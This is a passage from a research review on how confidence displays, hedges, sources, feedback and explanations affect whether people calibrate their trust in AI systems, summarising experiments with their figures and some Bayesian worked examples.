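The type of indicator mattered even less. Confidence labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is to be expected, because a forecast adds little once the result is known. Indicators could still be useful beforehand, when people have to decide whether to check the answer.

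Trust also fell further, on average, after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones (by 0.57 points against 0.41), and Warren and colleagues report that confident errors were especially damaging to trust. Part of the difference may be that high confidence had produced more favourable ratings to begin with, so trust had further to fall. But the interviewees also said that they could accept an error marked with low confidence, while a confident error would put them off the system.

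### Sources and the language of authority

Users can inspect a source themselves, but to rely on a confidence figure they have to trust the model's estimate. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources provided, or seeing what others had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. About 95 percent said they checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did.

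The benefit of a source depends on the user opening it. Warren and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people often didn't open the links they were given. In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), sources made people more confident in their answers, and checking the sources helped them judge when they could rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. A user who sees a link but doesn't open it may therefore become more confident without getting better at judging when to rely on the AI.

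The screenshot experiment gives a hint of this. Participants could not open the sources, and nothing in the screenshot let them confirm what the experts thought. Yet those who saw source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer. The difference was significant only against the confidence bubble (3.50 against 3.34 out of 5), so the effect is weak.

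Chatbots often appeal to authority in real answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message. About three quarters contained a checkable claim or recommendation and a relevant reply. Among these, 31.9 percent of answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.33 percent contained an explicit link. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely to include a link than answers that did not.

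Both figures need some correction. Software found the appeals to authority by matching patterns of words, and in a small audit only 67 percent of the matches were genuine. That would reduce the share to about 21 percent, still around 16 times the share with links. The software may also have missed some appeals. The saved records, in turn, may omit links that users saw. In the records from Perplexity, a search-based assistant, nearly 40 percent of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving link or source. The 1.33 percent therefore measures what the records preserve, and the share of users who had something to open was probably higher.

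### Hedges in real conversations

Biswas and Lin also looked at what users wrote next. A language model sorted the replies into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") and accepting, which meant carrying on without visible doubt. About 29 percent of replies checked or challenged the answer.

Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, when it showed signs of uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after hedged answers as after unhedged ones, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked an unhedged answer for every 70 who accepted it, about 11 would check a hedged answer for every 70 who accepted it.

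The pattern was clearer in technical help, where hedges were associated with more checking (1.08 times) but less challenging (0.86 times). Someone fixing a computer may respond to "this might be a driver problem" by asking how to confirm it. Overall, the topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did, but neither set of factors predicted them well.

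These are associations, so they don't show that hedges caused the checking. Models may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, where users would question the answers anyway. The effect of hedges could also be larger than measured, because the transcripts contain only what users typed to the chatbot. Suppose two people receive the same hedged medical answer. One believes it, the other doubts it and phones a pharmacist, and both then ask the chatbot about something else. Biswas and Lin's method would count both as accepting the answer. Checking elsewhere is often a better response to a hedge than asking the same model to confirm its answer, because the model may repeat its mistake.

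### Which formats changed behaviour?

The best evidence that expressing uncertainty changes reliance in a useful way is for hedges in the model's own words. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model hedged. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people overwhelmingly chose to look up the answer themselves when the model's answer began with clear doubt. The weak association in real conversations doesn't contradict these findings, because transcripts don't show whether people looked something up. But the benefit depends on models hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong, which current models don't do reliably.

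Shading words and scoring steps also changed people's behaviour, but neither improved their answers. A single score for the whole answer made people less sure of themselves but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answers elsewhere.

The large experiment by Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels, percentages and source icons changed participants' impressions slightly, but it gave participants no opportunity to check an answer or act on it. Whether these formats change what people do is still unknown. A fair test would need scores that track accuracy and a reliable way for participants to check answers. Without a way to check, participants could use even a perfect score only to identify doubtful answers.

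## Can users learn to correct for a misleading assurance?

Someone who uses a system often, and finds out each time whether it was right, may notice that it is right closer to 70 percent of the time when it displays "90 percent," and allow for that. If most users did this, a badly calibrated display would be a temporary problem. People can learn such corrections, sometimes within 50 attempts, but the best evidence comes from tasks where they found out the right answer immediately.

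### Announced accuracy and observed accuracy

The simplest assurance about a system is a single figure for its accuracy on past cases. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much this figure affects people's trust once they have seen the system work. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In each of 40 tasks, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The instructions gave the model's past accuracy as 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent, or gave no figure, but everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed people their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

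Before this screen, people who had read a figure of 90 or 95 percent generally followed the model more than the others did. The announced figure accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, and about 1.4 percent after it.

People who had read that the model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored only 80 percent, so they were not simply correcting for the announcement. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 3.4 percent of them. That would be a sensible reason to follow the model more, whatever accuracy had been announced.

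In a second experiment, the announced figure (60 or 90 percent) had no detectable effect after people had seen the model score 55 percent, but it still had an effect after they had seen the model score 100 percent. In a third experiment, the announced figures were further apart (50 and 90 percent) and continued to affect reliance at every level of observed accuracy. Seeing the model's accuracy weakened the announcement's influence but did not reliably remove it.

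*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added a confidence figure to each prediction in the same task. Its 1,224 participants saw a model whose confidence was either fairly low (50 to 80 percent) or high (80 to 100 percent) throughout. The table shows the effects after the halfway screen, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Trust rating |
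|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Announced accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The model's observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour. The model's displayed confidence changed people's stated beliefs but not how often they followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have used the displayed confidence as a starting point for those beliefs, because both were numbers from 0 to 1. The experiment compared generally confident models with generally unconfident ones, so it does not show whether people used differences in confidence to decide which predictions to follow.

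Observed accuracy also predicted later accuracy poorly. Every model got 16 of its 20 predictions right in the second half, so people who had seen 95 percent accuracy had reason to expect too much, and people who had seen 55 percent had reason to expect too little. Chance alone can produce misleading scores over so few tasks. A system that is right 80 percent of the time will score 65 percent or less on about 9 percent of 20-task runs.

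### Learning what a confidence figure means

To learn how often a system is right when it reports 90 percent confidence, users need to see results alongside the confidence figures, because an overall score doesn't show this. Participants saw both in an experiment by Li and Steyvers. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10 percent. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly.

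The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every verdict would score about 50 percent. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four confidence patterns.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
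|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to reject any verdict with confidence below about 75 percent. Participants accepted 62 percent of its wrong verdicts in the first ten trials but 19 percent in the last ten. By then, they did as well as people whose AI had the standard pattern.

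The reversed pattern, in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they assumed the opposite. Their average accuracy improved, but 44 percent of this group scored 60 percent or lower in the last 20 trials, and Li and Steyvers classed them as non-learners. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15 percent were non-learners.

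### A model of the correction

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate, *v*, of the chance that it is right. On trial *t*,

$$\ln\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Both sides use log odds, which turn 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into about 2.2 and 10 percent into about −2.2. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, determines how strongly the estimate responds to the AI's confidence. When *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the user's estimate equals the AI's confidence. A user with *w* = 0 ignores the AI's confidence.

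After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the result, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *δ* = *g* − *v*, is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates, *α<sub>b</sub>* and *α<sub>w</sub>*, set the size of each change. They can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

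Suppose a person in the overconfident group starts with baseline trust *b* = 0.6 and sensitivity *w* = 0.6, close to the estimated averages. The AI gives a verdict with 90 percent confidence, which is 2.2 in log odds. The person's estimate that the AI is right has log odds of 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.92, or a probability of 87 percent. The verdict is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.87. For wrong verdicts in this group, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.20, and sensitivity to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.2 = 0.50.

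The next time the AI reports 90 percent confidence, this person's estimate is 79 percent instead of 87. The error also lowers their estimates at other confidence levels. For a verdict at 50 percent, the estimate falls from 65 to 55 percent. Correcting for overconfidence can be quick because each error lowers the estimates at every confidence level.

By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to about −1.9, while sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. Someone with these values would accept verdicts with a displayed confidence above about 66 percent. That threshold is still slightly too low, because verdicts displayed at 70 percent were usually wrong.

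In the reversed group, lowering baseline trust is not enough, because sensitivity has to become negative. Learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, and non-learners with 0.01. Non-learners had therefore largely stopped using the confidence figure, which protected them from being misled but also kept them from benefiting from a very informative signal.

The estimated learning rate for sensitivity after a wrong verdict was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. If the AI is wrong at 70 percent confidence, the sensitivity of a learner who starts from the values above falls from 0.60 to 0.28, while a non-learner's falls only to 0.59. These rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same judgements that showed who had learned. The model matched 75 percent of individual judgements, so it summarises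 behaviour reasonably well, but people might have reached similar answers by trying simple rules such as "reject anything below 70".

### How informative does the signal have to be?

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate a system's confidence themselves, designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration. This seems optimistic, because a correction can change how users interpret each confidence level but cannot add information that the signal lacks. If warnings appear at random, for example, users can at best learn to ignore them.

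The confidence signal in this experiment was unusually good. Its AUROC before rounding was about 0.998, so right verdicts almost always had higher confidence than wrong ones (or lower, in the reversed pattern). An ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of verdicts correctly. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, the best estimate for gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of only 0.78. If a system with that AUROC is right half the time, a user following the best possible rule would judge only about 71 percent of its verdicts correctly, assuming bell-shaped distributions like those in the dot experiment. Users would probably take much longer to find that rule, because nearly three results in ten would contradict it.

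Users also make mistakes while they learn. With the overconfident AI, participants began at 55 percent accuracy. Each mistake lost them only a one-cent bonus, but that accuracy would be unacceptable if the verdicts were diagnoses. A developer who already has enough results to find the pattern could instead correct the figures in software, leaving users less to learn.

A correction learned on one topic may also fail on others. Liu and Cohan's translations of hedges into confidence levels often failed to carry over to new topics. Li and Steyvers did not test whether learning carries over to other topics or lasts beyond one short session.

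### What happens without feedback?

Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In one experiment, 203 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. For the first four questions, the model was either always right or always wrong. For the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and, on average, with 95 percent confidence. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

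| Share who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far less on the model that had been wrong, but without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. The model did not display a calibrated confidence figure, so this experiment concerns learning how reliable a system is in general, not what its confidence means.

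The 67 percent figure matters as much as the 21 percent. These students had learned from feedback that the model was reliable, and most then made an error by following it. A good record raises trust in all of a system's answers, including wrong ones, so feedback on past results does not replace a signal that marks doubtful answers.

People may also notice errors without changing what they do. In another of the experiments, students without feedback rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two models persuaded 89 and 90 percent of students on the last question. The students had been unsure about that question, which made them easier to persuade.

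*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates this problem from two others, in which feedback changes people's stated beliefs too little or not at all. More evidence might help if beliefs have changed too little, but users whose beliefs have changed without a change in reliance may need help applying what they know to their decisions. Few studies can distinguish these cases. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and risk, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than reported trust.

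### What do people use instead?

When people cannot see results, they may judge a system by whether it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave 301 people predictions from one of three models. All three models were right on 70 percent of the first 20 tasks, but one matched the majority's answers on 40 percent of those tasks, another on 70 percent and the third on all of them. The researchers had chosen tasks on which people tend to be confident. On the next ten tasks, where the models' predictions were identical, people relied more on a model if it had agreed with them more often.

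This rule of thumb works if the user's confident answers are usually right. If they aren't, it favours systems that share the user's mistakes. It could also mislead users about the system's confidence, because when the system confidently states a popular misconception, users who share it would see that confidence as reliable. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 tasks. After that, observed accuracy significantly affected reliance, and past agreement no longer did.

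In many real decisions, nobody can provide even that summary promptly. Lu and Yin mention college admissions and long-term investments, whose results may take years to appear. By then, a user may not remember what confidence the system displayed. Results can also be ambiguous. As Jones and colleagues point out, a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice from an AI.

Sometimes a user's decision prevents them from seeing the result, as when an operator distrusts a pump controller and never sees how it would have performed. Suppose a college's admissions system is underconfident and gives good applicants a 40 percent chance of graduating. If the college rejects everyone below 50 percent, it will never see that more of them would have graduated than the system predicted. But in the dot experiment, participants found out whether the AI was right even when they had rejected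 its verdict, so they could discover underconfidence as easily as overconfidence.

### Failures that are rare but serious

The AI in the dot experiment was wrong about 25 times in 50 trials, so participants had many errors to learn from. Suppose instead that a car displays 99.9 percent confidence before every trip but fails on one trip in 100. After 50 trips, about 60 percent of drivers will not have seen a failure, and their experience will seem to confirm the display. A driver whose first failure is a serious crash will learn too late that the display overstated the car's reliability.

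A long period without failures can also make users respond less to later evidence. Ayoub and colleagues describe a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which some drivers received no requests to take over during their first automated drive. When these drivers received such requests on a second drive, their trust did not fall. Conversely, a single failure by a system that expressed confidence can lower trust more than it should.

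More practice would not solve this for an individual driver. A driver would need about 3,000 trips without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the car fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. At two trips a day, this would take about four years, and a software update could make the earlier trips irrelevant. A company with 1,000 cars could collect as many trips in two days, but its drivers would then have to rely on the figure it announced, because they would have too little experience of their own to check it.

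## Do explanations calibrate trust or only raise it?

A driver whose car almost never fails learns little about its weak points from experience, but the manufacturer can describe them in advance or have the car explain its actions. Such explanations fall into three kinds. An explanation of a choice gives the reasons for a single output, such as the words that made a hotel review look fake. An explanation of errors gives the reasons a system sometimes goes wrong. A statement of strengths and weaknesses lists the kinds of cases a system handles well or badly, with or without reasons.

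Any of these can raise trust. An explanation calibrates trust only if it raises trust in correct outputs more than in incorrect ones, and many explanations have failed to do this in experiments.

### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which Cameron University students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave them advice.

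At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The explanation corrected undertrust in a reliable aid but produced overtrust in an unreliable one, probably because knowing why an aid makes errors doesn't show how common they are. An aid that looks for human shapes might sometimes mistake the shadow of a tree for a soldier, whether it is wrong on 5 percent of slides or 40 percent. A student could use the explanation well by checking slides with tree shadows more carefully and following the aid on the rest. The extra reliance on unreliable aids suggests that students instead took the explanation as a general excuse for errors.

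Understanding a fault can help people more when they have time to practise working with it. In studies of automated process control, operators' trust in a system with a permanent fault fell until they had both understood the fault and learned to work around it.

Explaining why the aid might err changed what people did, but the performance feedback that Dzindolet and colleagues tested tended to raise only the trust people reported.

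### Reasons for a single output

Most of the recent experiments test explanations of a choice. In an early comparison, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's guesses about strangers' incomes. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but explanations listing how much each personal detail had contributed to a guess did not. Even the scores did not make people's final decisions more accurate, perhaps because people knew little that the AI hadn't already taken into account.

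Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In the law school admission task, Guo and colleagues found that the main loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. An explanation that increases acceptance of right and wrong advice alike could not reduce that loss.

Explanations don't always raise trust. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which people did not reliably trust a more interpretable model more, while information about accuracy clearly increased their trust. Interpretability and accuracy information both had only modest effects on how well people did the task.

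A 2022 meta-analysis led by Schemmer found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than on their own, but no better than with the predictions alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and likewise found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. These results are averages, so some explanations could still help while others do harm.

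### When does an explanation carry information?

An explanation can calibrate trust only if it looks different to the reader when the output is wrong. For example, one question in the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon.

An explanation with that mistake might read: "Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. The midpoint is 6, so the answer is carbon." A reader can find and correct the mistake in a few seconds by adding 5 and 9 and halving the total, which gives 7, the atomic number of nitrogen.

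A different explanation for the same answer is "Carbon lies between boron and fluorine in the second row of the table." This is true and relevant, and it might well persuade someone in a hurry. But it is equally true of nitrogen and oxygen, so it gives no reason to prefer carbon.

The difference can be put in numbers. Let "pass" mean that an explanation seems sound to the reader. By Bayes' rule,

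$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The left side is the odds that the output is right after its explanation passes. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, which are 4 to 1 for a system that is right 80 percent of the time. The second fraction compares how often explanations pass when the output is right with how often they pass when it is wrong.

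If merely plausible explanations pass 95 percent of the time whether the output is right or wrong, a pass leaves the chance that the output is right at 80 percent, and a reader who trusts it more has made a mistake. If checkable explanations pass 95 percent of the time for right outputs but only 30 percent of the time for wrong ones, a pass raises the chance to about 93 percent and a failure lowers it to about 22 percent. Trust should then rise after a pass and fall sharply after a failure.

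These rates depend on the reader as well as the explanation. Someone who has forgotten the atomic numbers could still catch the faulty sum, but would not have noticed if the agent had given boron the wrong number. A chemist would catch either mistake. The same explanation can therefore calibrate one person's trust and only raise another's.

An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached its output and still not help the reader judge whether the output is right. Suppose an AI guesses that someone earns more than $80,000 because they work 53 hours a week. Those hours may be what determined the guess, but plenty of people who work 53 hours a week earn less, and the reader can't check which group this person belongs to. By contrast, a worked sum can help the reader check an answer even if the AI found it in some other way.

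### What readers notice

People often judge explanations by features that have little to do with whether the output is right, such as length in the experiments with long and short chatbot answers. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question predicted when their AI agents were correct, but that players responded more to surface similarity and to quotations from the question, which an agent can include just as easily when its answer is wrong.

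Players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. This suggests that explanations are more useful when tied to evidence the reader can see. But the figure covers only cases where the players had been wrong. If clues also persuaded players to give up right answers, some of the improvement came from the explanations being more convincing in general.

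Explanations may also help when their conclusions are wrong. When neither the players nor the AI agents had the right answer at first, the team still reached it in 5.5 percent of cases. A player who redoes the faulty sum about boron and fluorine learns more than that carbon is wrong. But the players also discussed each question with their teammates, so the explanations account for only part of this result.

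Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which features affect people's reliance on language models. They watched 16 people think aloud while using one, then ran an experiment with 308 others. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent.

The inconsistencies fit the account above, because a reader can spot two statements that contradict each other without knowing the subject. But this clue is absent when a model argues consistently for a false answer. Training models to write more coherent explanations could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, even if it makes errors rarer.

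### The cost of checking

A checkable explanation helps only people who check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. On this view, following an AI without looking closely can be a reasonable decision, and explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

Imagine an AI that points to the exit of a maze and is right 80 percent of the time. A right answer earns the user ten points, so following the AI blindly earns her eight on average. Solving a hard maze by hand always gives the right answer but takes effort worth five points, leaving her with five, so she will follow the AI. If the AI also highlights its route, tracing it takes effort worth one point and leaves her with nine, so she will check. If the explanation is instead a long paragraph of left and right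 turns, checking takes effort worth four points and leaves her with six, so she will go back to following blindly.

On an easy maze, she might lose only one point by solving it by hand. She would then check with or without the highlighted route as an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced it on hard mazes, where checking the AI without them took the most work.

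This is a good reply to the earlier failures, but it covers only some cases. Users can see whether a highlighted route crosses a wall, so the explanation nearly proves whether the answer is right. No such proof exists for a guess about a stranger's income, and reading a list of the details behind the guess takes effort without settling whether it is right.

The account also suggests that online experiments may understate what explanations can do. If a right answer in the maze were worth 50 points, following blindly would earn 40 and solving by hand 45, so the user would check even without help. Participants who stand to gain a few cents have less reason to read an explanation than a doctor choosing a treatment. But a doctor with a full waiting room gives up more with each minute spent checking. Prompts that make users think before they see the advice can also change the balance between the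 effort and benefit of checking.

### Stating strengths and weaknesses

A statement of strengths and weaknesses takes less effort to use, because the user doesn't have to follow any reasoning. Behzad and colleagues tested one with 272 people recruited online, who judged whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The participants saw each person's age, education, job type, working hours and a few other details. They made ten practice judgements and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and found out after each one whether they were right.

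The AI was right 80 percent of the time. To find its weak spots, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict which of the AI's outputs were mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The researchers considered showing the path through the tree, which would have indicated why the AI was prone to err, but left it out because they thought it would overwhelm participants.

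Other participants saw the AI's confidence in each verdict, a single statement that it was right 80 percent of the time, the verdict alone, or no AI advice. People without advice got 78.0 percent of the judgements right. Those who saw only the AI's verdict scored 79.0 percent, and those also told its overall accuracy scored 79.6 percent, neither a significant improvement. People shown confidence figures scored 82.5 percent, and people shown the AI's accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5 percent. Both groups did significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than the 80 percent they would have scored by always following the AI.

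The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the case-by-case figures were below 80 percent on four, which was a useful warning, and above 80 percent on the other four, which was misleading. The groups without case-by-case figures judged the same cases. The statistical results imply the following rates for someone of average age (37) who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

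| Shown with the AI's verdict | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts that had a low figure | Followed wrong verdicts that had a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| "Correct 80% of the time" | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 97% | 47% | 91% |

People who saw the general statement followed the AI more often in every column, though the increases for wrong verdicts were not statistically significant. The case-by-case figures were more useful because people followed wrong verdicts less often when the figure was low. But they followed wrong verdicts more often when the figure was high, so in total they followed about as many as people who saw only the verdict. Most of the gain in accuracy came from following more of the right verdicts.

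If people kept responding to the accuracy figures at these rates, the display would reduce reliance on wrong verdicts only if it gave a low figure to more than about three in ten of the AI's mistakes. Here the researchers arranged for half of the mistakes to get a low figure, and the decision tree itself was right only 66 percent of the time.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar individuals calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the evidence is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong verdicts or in how well they said they understood the AI. The group shown confidence figures had the higher score. The researchers had also picked cases where both figures fell on the same side of 80 percent, so the two groups received much the same information under different labels.

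### Disclosing a system's limits to the public

A broader kind of disclosure describes a system's limits once, before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 people in the United Kingdom who had no particular medical training. Each judged an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Every case came with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result.

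Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples. The others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment.

This is a serious flaw in a tool that people might use with their own phone cameras, and participants noticed it. They averaged 3.99 out of 5 on two questions that tested whether the demonstration had worked, compared with 3.40 for everyone else. But the demonstration did not significantly change their overall trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as a general tendency to trust AI.

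The demonstration had some effect on ratings of individual cases. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of its assessments that were right. On three of these measures, calibration differed significantly between people who saw the demonstration and people who saw no examples, but they call these differences inconsistent. People who saw the demonstration did not differ significantly from those who saw one confident and one unconfident example, so the warning about altered photographs may have added little.

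This is what one would expect if an explanation has to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones to calibrate trust. Participants learned that small changes to a photograph could alter the result, but not which of their 15 photographs were affected, so they could lower their trust in all the results or in none.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so this result doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people corrected for a misleading display after feedback.

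Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. Each person saw one of five sets of photographs. The set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductions added about 3 percent. Part of this gap may come from how calibration was measured. If everyone rated their trust at 70 percent, and the AI was right on 50 percent of one set and 75 percent of another, trust would be off by 20 points in the first and 5 in the second. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in the AI. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set accounted for 6.4 percent of the variation and the introductions added 5.4 percent.

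Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the demonstration would have changed what they did about a suspicious mole. They also barely distinguished between trusting an assessment, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate; the correlations between the three ratings were 0.87 to 0.93. Someone who had seen the demonstration might still behave more sensibly with their own phone, for example by taking a second photograph in better light and comparing the results. They would then be using a general warning to check a particular assessment, but participants could not try this because the photographs were fixed.

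## When does an assurance lower trust, and when is that a fault?

The demonstration with altered skin photographs gave people a good reason to trust an AI less, but their trust hardly changed. Other assurances do lower trust, as they should if it was higher than the system's performance warranted. The drop is a fault only if it makes trust match the system's performance less closely, or leads the user to reject outputs that are better than the alternative.

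Trust can fall because a system accurately reports low confidence, because it reports high confidence and is then wrong, because users learn that its confidence figures are unreliable, or because a reassurance makes them think of a danger they had not considered.

### Accurate reports of low confidence

An accurate report of low confidence is meant to lower trust. Drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and they handled the car's failure better than drivers whose trust had not changed.

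A fall in trust does harm if it spreads to outputs that deserve trust. A user who concludes from a few low confidence figures that the whole system is poor will reject its best work. To detect this, a researcher has to ask users about the high-confidence outputs separately.

Interviews by Luo and colleagues suggest that people react differently to such reports. After the virtual street crossings, one pedestrian took the car's display of its uncertainty as a sign of "the system's honesty". Two others trusted the car less because they doubted that a driverless car should make mistakes at all, and three felt less safe because the display made them more aware of danger. People who had assumed that the car could not misjudge them were right to lower their trust somewhat, even though the car stopped every time in this experiment.

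### How much should one confident error matter?

An error at high confidence is evidence about the confidence figures as well as the answer, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a user gives an 80 percent chance to the idea that a system's confidence is sound, so that its answers at 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. She gives the other 20 percent to the idea that it is overconfident and that only 70 percent of those answers are right. The system then gives a wrong answer with 95 percent confidence. This had a probability of 0.05 if the confidence was sound and 0.30 if it was not, so

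$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{error}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.04}{0.10} = 0.40$$

One error has halved her belief that the confidence is sound. A correct answer at 95 percent restores much less of that belief, because correct answers are common whether or not the confidence is sound. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so she needs about six to get back to 80 percent.

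| Stage | Belief that the confidence is sound | Expected accuracy of the next answer at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 80% | 90% |
| After the error | 40% | 80% |
| After three correct answers | 63% | 86% |
| After six correct answers | 81% | 90% |

She should use the last column to decide what to do. If she gets 70 percent of such tasks right herself, she should keep following the system even right after the error. If she gets 85 percent right, she should do the work herself until the system has given three correct answers, provided she can still see its results.

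An error at lower confidence is weaker evidence that a system is overconfident. If, at 60 percent confidence, a sound system is wrong 40 percent of the time and an overconfident one 50 percent, an error lowers her belief that the system is sound only from 80 to 76 percent. This fits reports from chatbot users, who told Warren and colleagues that they could accept an error marked with low confidence.

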